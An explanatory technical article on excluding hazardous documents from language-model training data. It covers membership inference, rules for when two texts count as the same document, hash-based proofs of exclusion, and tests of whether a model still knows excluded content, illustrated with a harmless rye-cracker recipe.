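# Document membership and knowledge presence when hazardous text is excluded from AI training data

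## How hazardous documents are filtered out of training data and how outsiders check

Document membership means that a text was in a language model's training data, under some stated rule for what counts as the same text. Knowledge presence means that the trained model can output or use the information in the text, whether it learned that information from the text or elsewhere. A developer can truthfully announce that it kept a specific hazardous text (the target document) out of training even though the model has the knowledge in it. People often treat membership as a stand-in for knowledge, so such an announcement can mislead them.

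### What goes into a model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, the long first stage of training. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the tokens that actually came next somewhat more probable.

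The training data contains too much text for any person to read a meaningful fraction of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, source code, material from partners, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models.

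Loss is the number that training pushes down. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens it is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really occurred:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. At one tenth, it is about 2.30. Low loss means the model predicted the text well, which can happen because it trained on that text, because it trained on similar texts, or because the text is easy to predict. Checking a developer's claim from outside is difficult mostly because these causes are hard to tell apart.

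### Why developers take documents out

Certain kinds of training data contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Letting a model learn this material and suppressing it afterwards works badly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a report on Anthropic's own experiments, gives the difficulty of removing knowledge after pretraining as the reason for filtering before it. The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing safeguards on such models. The paper's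 own models, which were trained without the filtered text, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related material.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier labs do basic filtering of their training data. Some filters delete particular files by matching them against a list. Others use a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for hazard, to remove everything on a subject.

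Public descriptions of the filtering give few details. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* mentions safety classifiers that "help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content". OpenAI also filtered the data for its open-weight model "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Both statements describe a process, but neither lists any documents or includes any guarantee about what the finished model is unable to tell a user. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the labs "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

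### Three claims that sound alike

A developer that says it excluded a hazardous document might be making any of three claims. The narrowest is a file claim, which means that the developer removed the files on a list it had. A copy claim is broader and means that no copy of the document remained anywhere in the training data. A content claim means that the model itself lacks the information in the document.

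A harmless example shows how they differ. Suppose a baker posts a recipe for rye crackers on a blog: 200 grams of rye flour, 60 grams of butter, a teaspoon of caraway, twelve minutes at 190 °C. A developer puts the page on its exclusion list and deletes it by hash-matching, a method that compares short fingerprints computed from files and that OpenAI says it may use against illegal content. But a recipe-sharing site has reposted the text under its own header, with one typo corrected. That page has a different fingerprint, so it stays. A newspaper columnist has also reworked the recipe, telling readers to rub two ounces of butter into seven ounces of rye flour, add some caraway, and bake the crackers for twelve minutes at 375 °F.

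The file claim is true here because the listed page is gone. The copy claim is false if the rule for sameness counts a repost with a new header as a copy. If the developer then finds and deletes the repost, the copy claim becomes true under any rule that compares wording. The content claim can still be false, even though nobody has lied, because a model that learned the column can tell a user how much butter to use and how long to bake.

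A subject filter, which would remove every page about crackers, addresses the content claim more directly but doesn't establish it either. Chen and colleagues scored every document for hazard, deleted those above a threshold, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Blind guessing gives 25%, so two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained. Anthropic, writing about an experimental method called GRAM, says some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

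### Scoring a single document

Outsiders who can't inspect the training data have to work from the model's behaviour. Membership inference means using that behaviour to guess whether a given text was in the training data. Researchers call its methods "attacks" because the field grew out of privacy research, where the person guessing is an adversary. Each method gives a text a membership score, and the tester declares the text a member if the score passes a threshold.

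In the simplest method, the tester runs the text through the model, computes the loss $L(x)$, and treats low loss as a sign of membership. The score is $-L(x)$, following the convention that a higher score means a more likely member. The tester needs the probabilities the model assigns, which are available if the weights are public or the developer's interface returns them.

Loss alone confuses familiar texts with easy ones. Suppose the cracker recipe has a loss of 2.0 and a page of boilerplate legal text that the model never met has a loss of 1.0. On loss alone the boilerplate looks like the member. The usual repair is a second model, the reference model, which should resemble the target model but should not have trained on the text. The ratio score divides one loss by the other:

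$$r(x) = \frac{L_{\text{target}}(x)}{L_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model's loss on the recipe is 2.5, the ratio is 0.8. The target model's loss is lower than a comparable model's, which suggests membership. If both models have a loss of 1.0 on the boilerplate, the ratio is 1, which gives no evidence either way. Again, low values point to membership, so the ratio has to be negated to make a score that is higher for likely members.

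Papers differ in how they combine the target model's loss with the reference model's. Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe a ratio of perplexities (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and call a text a member when the target model's loss is lower than the reference model's. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, subtract the reference loss from the target loss. The choice can change how texts rank, because a fall from 4.0 to 3.8 and a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 are the same difference but give ratios of 0.95 and 0.80.

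A good reference model is hard to find. It should have trained on the same kind of data as the target model but share few documents with it, and Duan and colleagues point out that developers who all collect data from the web end up with overlapping collections. If the reference model had also trained on the recipe, its loss on the recipe would be low too, and an outsider comparing the two losses could not tell that the target model had trained on it.

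### How to read the results

To test a method, researchers need texts whose status they already know. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard game. A researcher flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, they draw a text at random from the training data; if tails, they draw one from a held-out set that the model never saw. They then score the text with the method and repeat the process many times.

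AUC summarizes the outcome as the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots members caught against false alarms as the threshold changes.

AUC can make a method look better than it is, because it averages over thresholds that produce too many false positives to support an accusation. The true positive rate at 1% false positives is a stricter measure. It is the share of members that pass a threshold only 1% of non-members pass, and random guessing would score 1%.

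Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when members are rare. If 200 of 100,000 documents are members, a method that detects 3.8% of members at that rate flags about 8 members and about 1,000 non-members.

### Why one pass leaves so little trace

Membership inference on pretraining data is weak, mainly because a model typically trains on each text about once, among trillions of other tokens. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters and found AUCs below 0.6 in every domain except computer code. They attributed this to the size of the data, the single pass, and the amount of repetition in text, which makes members hard to distinguish from non-members.

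Earlier papers had reported much better results because their members were Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff and their non-members were articles from after it. The two groups differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate them without using the model. Maini and colleagues showed the problem by replacing the older articles with others that had been held out of the model's training data. A leading method still labelled these replacements members, with an AUC of 0.7.

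Wang and colleagues removed this flaw in 2026. They took a model partway through training on shuffled texts and compared a random sample of the texts already used with a random sample of those not yet used, so the two groups differed only in membership. On models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published methods had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

Those methods used little compute, and using more helps somewhat. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, 128 for each attack. The AUC still stayed under 0.7 after one pass over a dataset of the usual size for the model. When they trained a small model on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked highest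 in one model, 713 were members, but they could not get the model to reproduce any of these word for word with meaningful probability, so a text can be detectable without being recoverable.

The most careful measurement so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026). Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues re-ran the official last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair at random. Their reference model was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions and is a closer reference than any real auditor will have.

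Inserting a new document once had a clear effect on average, with the inserted document gaining more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The measure was poor at judging individual documents, with an AUC of 0.767 and a true positive rate of 3.8% at 1% false positives. (The "reference ratio" is actually a difference of average log-probabilities, the same quantity that Duan and colleagues use with the sign reversed.) Loss alone had an AUC of 0.519. The AUC was 0.603 when the reference was the public checkpoint from before that stage, which an outsider can download.

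Detection of scientific papers rose with repetition, from 6% after one copy to 41% after four and 79% after eight, at a false positive rate of 1%. The rates for four and eight copies are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

The 3.8% figure means that the test wrongly clears about 96 in 100 documents that were in training. A developer who cites a low membership score has therefore given almost no evidence that the target document was absent.

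### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a collection of documents by combining weak evidence from all of them. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the tester starts with a suspect set, such as an author's published chapters, and a held-out set of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, such as the author's unpublished drafts. The tester splits both sets in half. Using one half of each, the tester computes 52 membership scores for every text and fits a simple linear model to learn which scores separate suspect from held-out texts in this genre. The tester then applies the fitted linear model to the remaining halves and runs a t-test on the difference between the two sets' averages. This gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect set.

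On models with known training data, the method used 1,000 texts to detect training in all 20 sections of the Pile, a public training dataset, and it raised no false alarms when both sets were held-out text. To detect training four times out of five, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with their near-perfect reference and 87 with the public checkpoint.

Dataset inference depends on the held-out texts being of the same kind as the documents being tested. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences in topic and vocabulary between blog posts caused significant rates of false positives. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried dataset inference and two related methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. Dataset inference did well when the held-out texts matched,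 with 28 of 32 correct on small samples from the Pile, but produced false positives when they didn't. Matched texts are hard to obtain for hazardous documents, because an auditor would need a stock of comparable hazardous papers that never reached the web.

Banaei and colleagues measured the error that a mismatched comparison set can cause. The average log-probability of scientific papers they never inserted still rose by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers from the same archive. Insertion added about another 0.023. When they compared sets of 13 never-inserted papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. An auditor who compared a list of excluded recipes with car manuals could likewise accuse a developer of training on recipes it had removed.

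## When two texts count as the same document

Someone running a membership test has to guess at the training data from outside, but even someone who can read all of it needs a rule for what counts as a match. Liu (2025), in a set of conference slides titled *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes a writer who sues a developer over an article and receives 10 trillion tokens of training data to search. The writer can easily search for an exact copy, but the data might also contain the article with different capitalisation, in paraphrase or in Chinese. The writer has to decide which of these versions count before saying whether the article is in the data.

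Regulators would run into the same problem. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe a form of disclosure called membership access, in which an outsider submits a document and the developer says whether it was in the training data. No policy required this when they wrote, and they note that its feasibility depends on how long and distinctive the text is, since "overlap itself is a fuzzy concept". A developer's "no" is hard to interpret unless the developer also states its rule for deciding what counts as the same document.

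### Five rules, roughly from strict to loose

Under the strictest rule, which hash-matching uses, two texts are the same document only if their files are identical byte for byte. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 turns each file into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same number. Changing a single comma produces an unrelated number, so comparing hashes doesn't show how similar two files are. A developer can remove formatting and convert the text to lowercase before hashing so that those differences don't affect the result, but one changed word still prevents a match.

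A looser rule looks for a shared n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive tokens that occurs in both texts. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, define it this way. A text $x$ is a member of a dataset $D$, made up of texts $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}, \dots$, if

$$\text{n-grams}(x)\,\cap\,\bigcup_i \text{n-grams}(x^{(i)}) \neq \varnothing$$

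So $x$ counts as a member if it shares a single run of $n$ tokens with any part of the data. The rule is deliberately broad, so it errs toward counting too many texts as members rather than too few. How broad it is depends on $n$. If $n$ is the full length of $x$, only a verbatim copy counts. If $n$ is 5, a text can count because it shares a stock phrase like "at the end of the" with the data, even if they have nothing else in common. Developers who check whether test questions have leaked into their training data use lengths between these extremes. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and for Llama 3, Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens.

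Jaccard similarity measures how much two texts share overall. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in the two texts, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of n-grams that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Computing it for every pair of documents in a web-sized collection would take far too long, so developers estimate it with a method called MinHash. A program runs every n-gram of a document through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. (Pool the n-grams of both documents: each is equally likely to give the smallest result, and the two documents agree exactly when that n-gram is one they share.) Repeating this with 128 different hash functions, say, gives each document a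 signature of 128 numbers, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree is an estimate of $J$. Developers use MinHash mostly for deduplication, where they keep one text out of each group of near-copies. A typical threshold is 0.8.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, counted here in tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, build their definition of membership on a distance of this kind. Around a text $s$ of $\ell$ tokens they draw a "ball" that contains every text of the same length within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

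$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\, y : d(y,s) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

They call $s$ a member if any stretch of the training data falls inside the ball. A text is a non-member only if the developer trained on nothing within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Leaving out the text itself is therefore not enough. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero reduces the definition to verbatim matching. The definition does not specify the distance $d$ or the tolerance. In one of their experiments, on 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits.

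The loosest rule counts two texts as the same if they give the reader the same information. This rule is closest to what worries people about hazardous documents, but nobody has an efficient way to apply it to a whole training set. A program can convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, but Liu rejects this method because it takes too much computation for trillions of tokens. Cooper and colleagues raise another problem, that measures of similar meaning tend to mix up what a model memorized with what it generalized.

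The order from strict to loose is approximate, because each rule depends on a number that someone has to choose. A rule that requires a single shared 5-gram is much easier to meet than one that requires a Jaccard similarity of 0.8.

### One passage under several rules

If a bad scan of a 100-token passage from the rye cracker page gets every tenth token wrong, from position 10 to position 100, the other ninety tokens are still right and any reader would recognise the passage.

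The errors leave ten intact runs of nine tokens. Each run contains five 5-grams, so 50 of the original passage's 96 5-grams remain, assuming none occurs twice. The scanned passage also has 96 5-grams, of which 46 are new. Together the two passages have 96 + 46 = 142 distinct 5-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 50/142, or about 0.35.

| Rule | What it finds | Same text? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical file hash | Different hashes | No |
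| Shared run of 50 tokens | Longest shared run is 9 | No |
| Shared run of 13 tokens | Longest shared run is 9 | No |
| Shared run of 8 tokens | 20 shared runs | Yes |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, on 5-grams | 0.35 | No |
| At most 10 token edits | 10 edits | Yes |

The Jaccard figure is so low because one wrong token changes every 5-gram that contains it, usually five of them. A threshold of 0.8 therefore allows very few scattered errors. If the passage has two wrong tokens, well apart and away from its ends, the similarity is 86/106, or 0.81. With three such tokens it is 81/111, or 0.73, and deduplication would keep both texts.

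The position of the errors also matters. If the ten wrong tokens were the last ten of the passage, the first 90 would match in one unbroken run and the Jaccard similarity would be 0.81. The two passages would then count as the same text under every rule in the table except the file hash. The edit distance is 10 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for finding copies with scattered errors.

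Edit distance counts every token equally, though, regardless of how much it matters. If the scanner garbled ten instances of "the" and "and", the recipe would still work. If it only changed 190 °C to 90 °C, the text would be one edit from the original but would leave the dough raw. The newspaper column that reworked the recipe in ounces and Fahrenheit gives the correct temperature, yet it is many token edits from the original.

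### Passages and whole documents

Both formal definitions work best on short passages, but a developer's claim is usually about a document. A paper of 8,000 tokens contains 7,951 overlapping windows of 50 tokens, so anyone who applies a passage rule to the whole paper must also decide how many windows have to match. If one is enough, a news story that quotes a paragraph makes the paper a member, but if nearly all have to match, a copy without the bibliography may not count.

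Cooper and colleagues ran into this when they needed a book that Meta's Llama 3.1 could not have trained on. They used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel published after the model's training cutoff. The novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which is almost certainly in the training data, so they removed quotations like these before using the book for comparison.

Comparing whole documents can miss excerpts of hazardous text. The part of a long paper that worries a safety team may fill one page. A web page that reproduces only that part contains a small fraction of the paper's n-grams, so its Jaccard similarity to the whole paper is close to zero even if the excerpt is exact. A developer who wants to exclude the information would do better to identify the passages that contain it and search for each one separately.

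### Deleting text and training again

Liu and colleagues deleted every n-gram match for a text from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. If n-gram matching captured everything that matters, the new model would be unable to reproduce the text. Retraining from scratch is the most thorough removal available, and researchers who try to make trained models forget things treat it as the standard their shortcuts should match.

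They trained models with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in four sizes from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass over the same 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Then they gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and let it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. If the model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly, they added the 50-token sequence to that model's deletion list. The lists ranged from 76,648 sequences for the smallest model to 175,813 for the largest.

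To delete the sequences, they slid a 50-token window over the training data and removed the window whenever it shared an $n$-gram with anything on the list. They did this separately for four values of $n$. At $n = 50$ this removes only verbatim copies, while at $n = 5$ a single shared 5-gram is enough to remove a window. After each deletion they trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and prompted it with the same 25-token openings.

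| Deletion rule | Training tokens kept | Still completed, 1.6 billion parameters | Still completed, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim (50 tokens) | 99.95% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Shared 20-gram | 99.4% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Shared 10-gram | 98.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Shared 5-gram | 69.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

After verbatim deletion, the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed about 60,700 of its 151,598 deleted sequences word for word. The smallest model completed 48% of its own list. Shorter n-grams lowered the share but deleted much more text. To remove the larger model's sequences, which total about 7.6 million tokens, the 5-gram rule deleted more than 10 billion tokens, almost a third of the training data, and the model still completed about 1,650 of the sequences.

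(Liu and colleagues also tried sequences of 100 tokens and describe similar results. The percentages they print for that run are the same as the 50-token ones to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so only the description is of use.)

Many of the survivors after verbatim deletion came from text that websites repeat with small variations, such as study-guide citations, genealogy pages and plant descriptions. One was the opening of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Liu and colleagues picked a few survivors at random, searched the original training data for text within 20 token edits of each, and found near-duplicates every time. One near-duplicate of the Sixth Amendment text was missing a comma and spelled "State" with a small "s", which is enough to prevent a 50-token match.

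After 5-gram deletion, the survivors were mostly sequences that a model can continue without having trained on them, such as the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet, or a repeated heading. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the survivors to two other models that had trained on different text, and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro which sequences looked like patterns. By all three measures, the share of predictable sequences rose as the deletion rule became stricter. They found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model produces a deleted text that it could neither piece together from similar texts nor continue as an obvious pattern.

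The 40% figure does not carry over to an arbitrary excluded document. Every sequence was on the list because a model had memorized it after a single pass, and models tend to memorize text that appears many times. If a hazardous paper exists only on one obscure server, a model trained without it would probably be much less likely to reproduce its text. A document that people have reposted and excerpted for years is much more like the sequences on the list. The test is also narrow because it requires 25 exact tokens. A model that had learned the facts in the plant descriptions but not their wording would fail it.

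Even so, the experiment shows that a model can output a text that the developer deleted from its training data. Liu and colleagues warn that removing a harmful sequence from the data may therefore not stop a model from generating it. The training data in this experiment consisted of ordinary web pages, but they also confirm that people can deliberately build training sets to defeat n-gram rules.

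### Are near-duplicates members?

Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram membership is inadequate. Filtering with a large $n$ misses texts that any reader would call copies, filtering with a small $n$ deletes a third of the data, and no single value works for everything. They want researchers to also use other measures of similarity, and suggest that the unit of data could be a group of similar sequences.

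Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues have mislabelled the survivors as non-members. They argue that if the training data contained the Sixth Amendment with a comma missing, then the model was trained on the Sixth Amendment, and a model that completes it has memorized training data. They call near-duplicates "functionally members" and would widen the membership rule to include them. Because they are defending the use of memorized output as evidence in copyright disputes, they don't want the 40% read as showing that models recite texts they never trained on.

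The two papers' positions are closer than they sound in this exchange, and Percy Liang of Stanford is an author of both. Liu and colleagues found the near-duplicates themselves and offered them as the explanation. An early draft of their paper, which Liu reproduces in the slides, says that completing a sequence would still be strong evidence of membership. Nobody disputes what was in the data, and most of the argument is over whether to say "the model completed a non-member" or "the rule failed to recognise a member".

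Liu and colleagues think a better measure of distance between texts would not solve the problem, because it would still look only at the text of the dataset, and whoever prepared the data may have put information into it in other ways. The draft in the slides adds that membership "in spirit" may be impossible to define with fixed rules. Cooper and colleagues, however, think an openly stated tolerance is good enough.

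The surviving sequences partly support each side. A small tolerance works well for the Sixth Amendment, but less well for a numbered list of the form "1 Problem 1, 2 Problem 2" that survived 10-gram deletion. One of the list's neighbours in the training data is the same list with "Article" in place of "Problem", so nearly every item differs by a token, and five edits in 50 tokens would not cover the difference. The 20 edits that Liu and colleagues allowed in their search would, but a tolerance of 20 also groups pages that merely share a template. Two of the neighbours they print are advertisements from the same essay-writing service, one for an essay on cybercrime and the other for one on Lady Macbeth. Cooper and colleagues don't need a tolerance that wide, because they handle predictable sequences separately, by checking whether the model generates comparable untrained text just as readily.

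*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, takes a third position, treating the presence of the exact text and the presence of a near-duplicate as separate questions. In its notation, $E = 1$ if the exact text was in the training data and $F = 1$ if a non-identical near-duplicate was. The dispute is over the case $E = 0$ and $F = 1$, where the exact text was absent but a near-duplicate was present. Verbatim matching classifies that text as a non-member, while Cooper and colleagues' rule classifies it as a member if the near-duplicate falls within the tolerance. Yiyong Liu and colleagues recommend that an auditor state which question a test answers, and give no verdict on the exact text unless the auditor can rule out near-duplicates.

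They keep $E$ because some disputes depend on it. A news agency that wants to show that a developer copied from its site, and not from a newspaper that ran the same story with a new headline, needs to know whether the developer used the exact file. $F$ depends on a similarity threshold. In their main experiment, near-duplicates are texts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5 on 5-grams, so the badly scanned cracker passage, at 0.35, would not belong to the original's family. They also deduplicated at a threshold of 0.8 and retrained, but near-duplicates between 0.5 and 0.8 stayed in the data and still made absent texts look like members.

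For hazardous documents, Cooper and colleagues' definition is the better one. If the concern is what a document teaches, it doesn't matter whether the model learned it from a copy with a missing comma, and a definition that calls such a document "excluded" gives the developer credit for nothing useful. But their definition allows only for small differences in wording. Any ball small enough to keep the two essay advertisements apart also leaves out a careful paraphrase, so a document can be a "non-member" in their sense while the cracker recipe remains in the newspaper column.

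### What a proof of exclusion covers

A mathematical proof that the developer left the document out would usually start from hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper on how to value training data, describes the standard construction, called a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. It then publishes the root. Changing any document would change its hash and, in turn, the root, so the developer can't later alter the list unnoticed.

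To prove that a particular document is on the list, the developer reveals its hash and the neighbouring hashes on the way up, about 30 of them for a billion documents. Proving absence takes one more step. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, it can show the two adjacent entries between which the missing hash would have to fall. (Somebody also has to check that the list really is in order.)

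The tree fixes a list of documents, but a developer could publish one list and train on another. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system to check for this. At every training update, it records hashes of the data in the batch and a compact fingerprint of the model's weights before and after. It then replays a random sample of the updates to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. With the system running on a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, which is low overhead for a check of this kind.

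The system supports exclusion queries, which check a developer's claim to have withheld a text. But it protects against false claims of this sort only in fully open training, where the verifier has the training data as well as the model, and developers who worry about hazardous text rarely work that way. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with or imitate a scrambled checking program that runs alongside the training.

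Sampling also makes it easy to miss a single document. Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of updates and caught nearly all cheating large enough to meaningfully poison a model. But if a developer slipped a document into a single update and declared other data in its place, the system would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of replaying that update. If undeclared text went into 300 updates, the chance of catching at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

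Even if all of this works perfectly, the proof covers only exact text. Liu and Sharma's system does better than a list of file hashes because its rolling hash lets a verifier look up fragments as well as whole files. A verifier who looked up a sentence from the cracker page would find it in the repost, despite the new header. In the badly scanned passage, every run of ten tokens contains an error, so a verifier who looked up any fragment that long would find nothing.

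Could the developer hash the near-duplicates too, and prove that they are all absent? There are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of ways to replace ten tokens in a 100-token passage is roughly

$$\binom{100}{10}\times 50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{60}$$

and that leaves out insertions and deletions. To establish non-membership in Cooper and colleagues' sense, someone has to compare the document with the training text itself. An outsider who holds only hashes can't do that. The developer has to run the search and ask for trust, or let an auditor in to run it, or prove that it ran the search correctly, which is a much bigger computation to prove than a lookup in a sorted list.

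The search also takes a lot of computation, according to Liu and colleagues, who searched for neighbours of only a handful of sequences, on a dataset hundreds of times smaller than the one behind a frontier model. A developer with a short list of hazardous passages has an easier job than one who wants to deduplicate everything, because it only has to compare the data with the list rather than with itself. For a few hundred passages, that seems worth the computation.

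How much the same hash proof shows therefore depends on which view one follows. Under the verbatim rule, it proves that the document is absent, and no further evidence is needed. Liu and colleagues would accept the proof but ask the developer to report other measures of overlap as well. For Cooper and colleagues, it establishes non-membership at a tolerance of zero, which is nearly worthless for a widely copied document. Yiyong Liu and colleagues would record that $E = 0$ and that $F$ is unknown.

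A developer could make a much more useful claim, without any new cryptography, by saying which passages it searched for and how close a match had to be. For the cracker page, it might say that no 50-token stretch of the recipe appears anywhere in the training data with five or fewer token edits. The newspaper column would not make that claim false, but the repost would, and so would the bad scan, because any 50 consecutive tokens of the scan contain exactly five errors.

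## What it means for a model to know a document's content

A developer's account of which passages it searched for, and how close a match had to be, describes only its data. Determining whether the finished model can tell someone how to bake the crackers also requires a definition of knowing. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) counts as knowledge only what a model has retained independently of the wording it trained on. Under this definition, a model that can only reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorized the sentence but does not know the fact, because it cannot use the fact in other contexts.

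That definition is reasonable, but testers need something they can measure. Researchers measure at least four different things, and a model can pass one test while failing another.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to give the model the opening of a document and check whether it continues word for word. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) trained models on documents about invented events and checked whether the models could produce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly. For the cracker page, the tester would type the header and the first line and see whether the model produced the rest of the blogger's recipe.

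Extraction means answering questions that the document doesn't contain, such as "How hot should the oven be for rye crackers?" One right answer is weak evidence, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask four questions about each fact. Two are differently worded questions about the item that comes later in the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two are differently worded questions about the earlier item ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). They count a fact as known only if the model gets more than half of its attempts right on each of the four questions. A weaker category, "encoded", covers facts that the model can supply when given the original text leading up to them.

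A harder test is whether the model uses the content in a task that never mentions it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents claiming that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged which temperature each response fitted better. For the cracker recipe, a tester could tell the model that they have 500 grams of rye flour and an American oven, and check whether its answer uses 150 grams of butter and about 375 °F.

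The last test is for content that the model can't currently produce. The tester trains the model on the content again and compares the number of updates it needs with the number needed by a model that was never trained on the content. If it needs far fewer, the model retained something from the earlier training. The idea comes from psychology, where Hermann Ebbinghaus used it in 1885 to study forgetting.

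Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, ran this test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". A model might relearn that fact quickly just because it had seen the name Myrorak in training, so the control runs trained it on both Myrorak and zoridium, but never together. Zhou then trained the model on a stream of new facts until it had partly forgotten the old ones, and retrained it on each old fact. Facts the model had never been trained on took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to learn. Previously learned facts took about 0.69 fewer updates than the control, a saving of 18%. This saving is small and comes from one small model that had not forgotten completely, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how to run the test than as a guide to how large a gap to expect.

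### Which kind of knowing is dangerous

The ability to use a document's content in a new task matters most for hazard, because a person who wants to misuse the document needs advice that fits their own equipment, mistakes and gaps in knowledge. Extraction matters almost as much, because someone who can get direct answers from the model can do some of the adapting without help. Relearning matters mainly for open-weight models, and a filtered model has to pass the relearning test if its developer wants to release the weights.

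Recitation is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, although it suits many copyright disputes. As Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out, models very often learn facts without being able to recite any document that contains them. A model that learned the newspaper column about the crackers could fail every recitation test on the blog page and still give the right oven temperature.

Reciting a document is also not sufficient for knowing its content, because a model can reproduce a text perfectly and be unable to answer a simple question about it. Recitation can still be harmful, since someone who has the opening of a hazardous paper could get the model to continue it and then read the rest. But most people asking for help don't know how the paper starts.

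### 100,000 invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the clearest evidence that a model can recite a text without being able to extract the facts in it. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program then wrote each person a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per fact, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Since the people don't exist, a model trained on the biographies could only have learned the facts from them.

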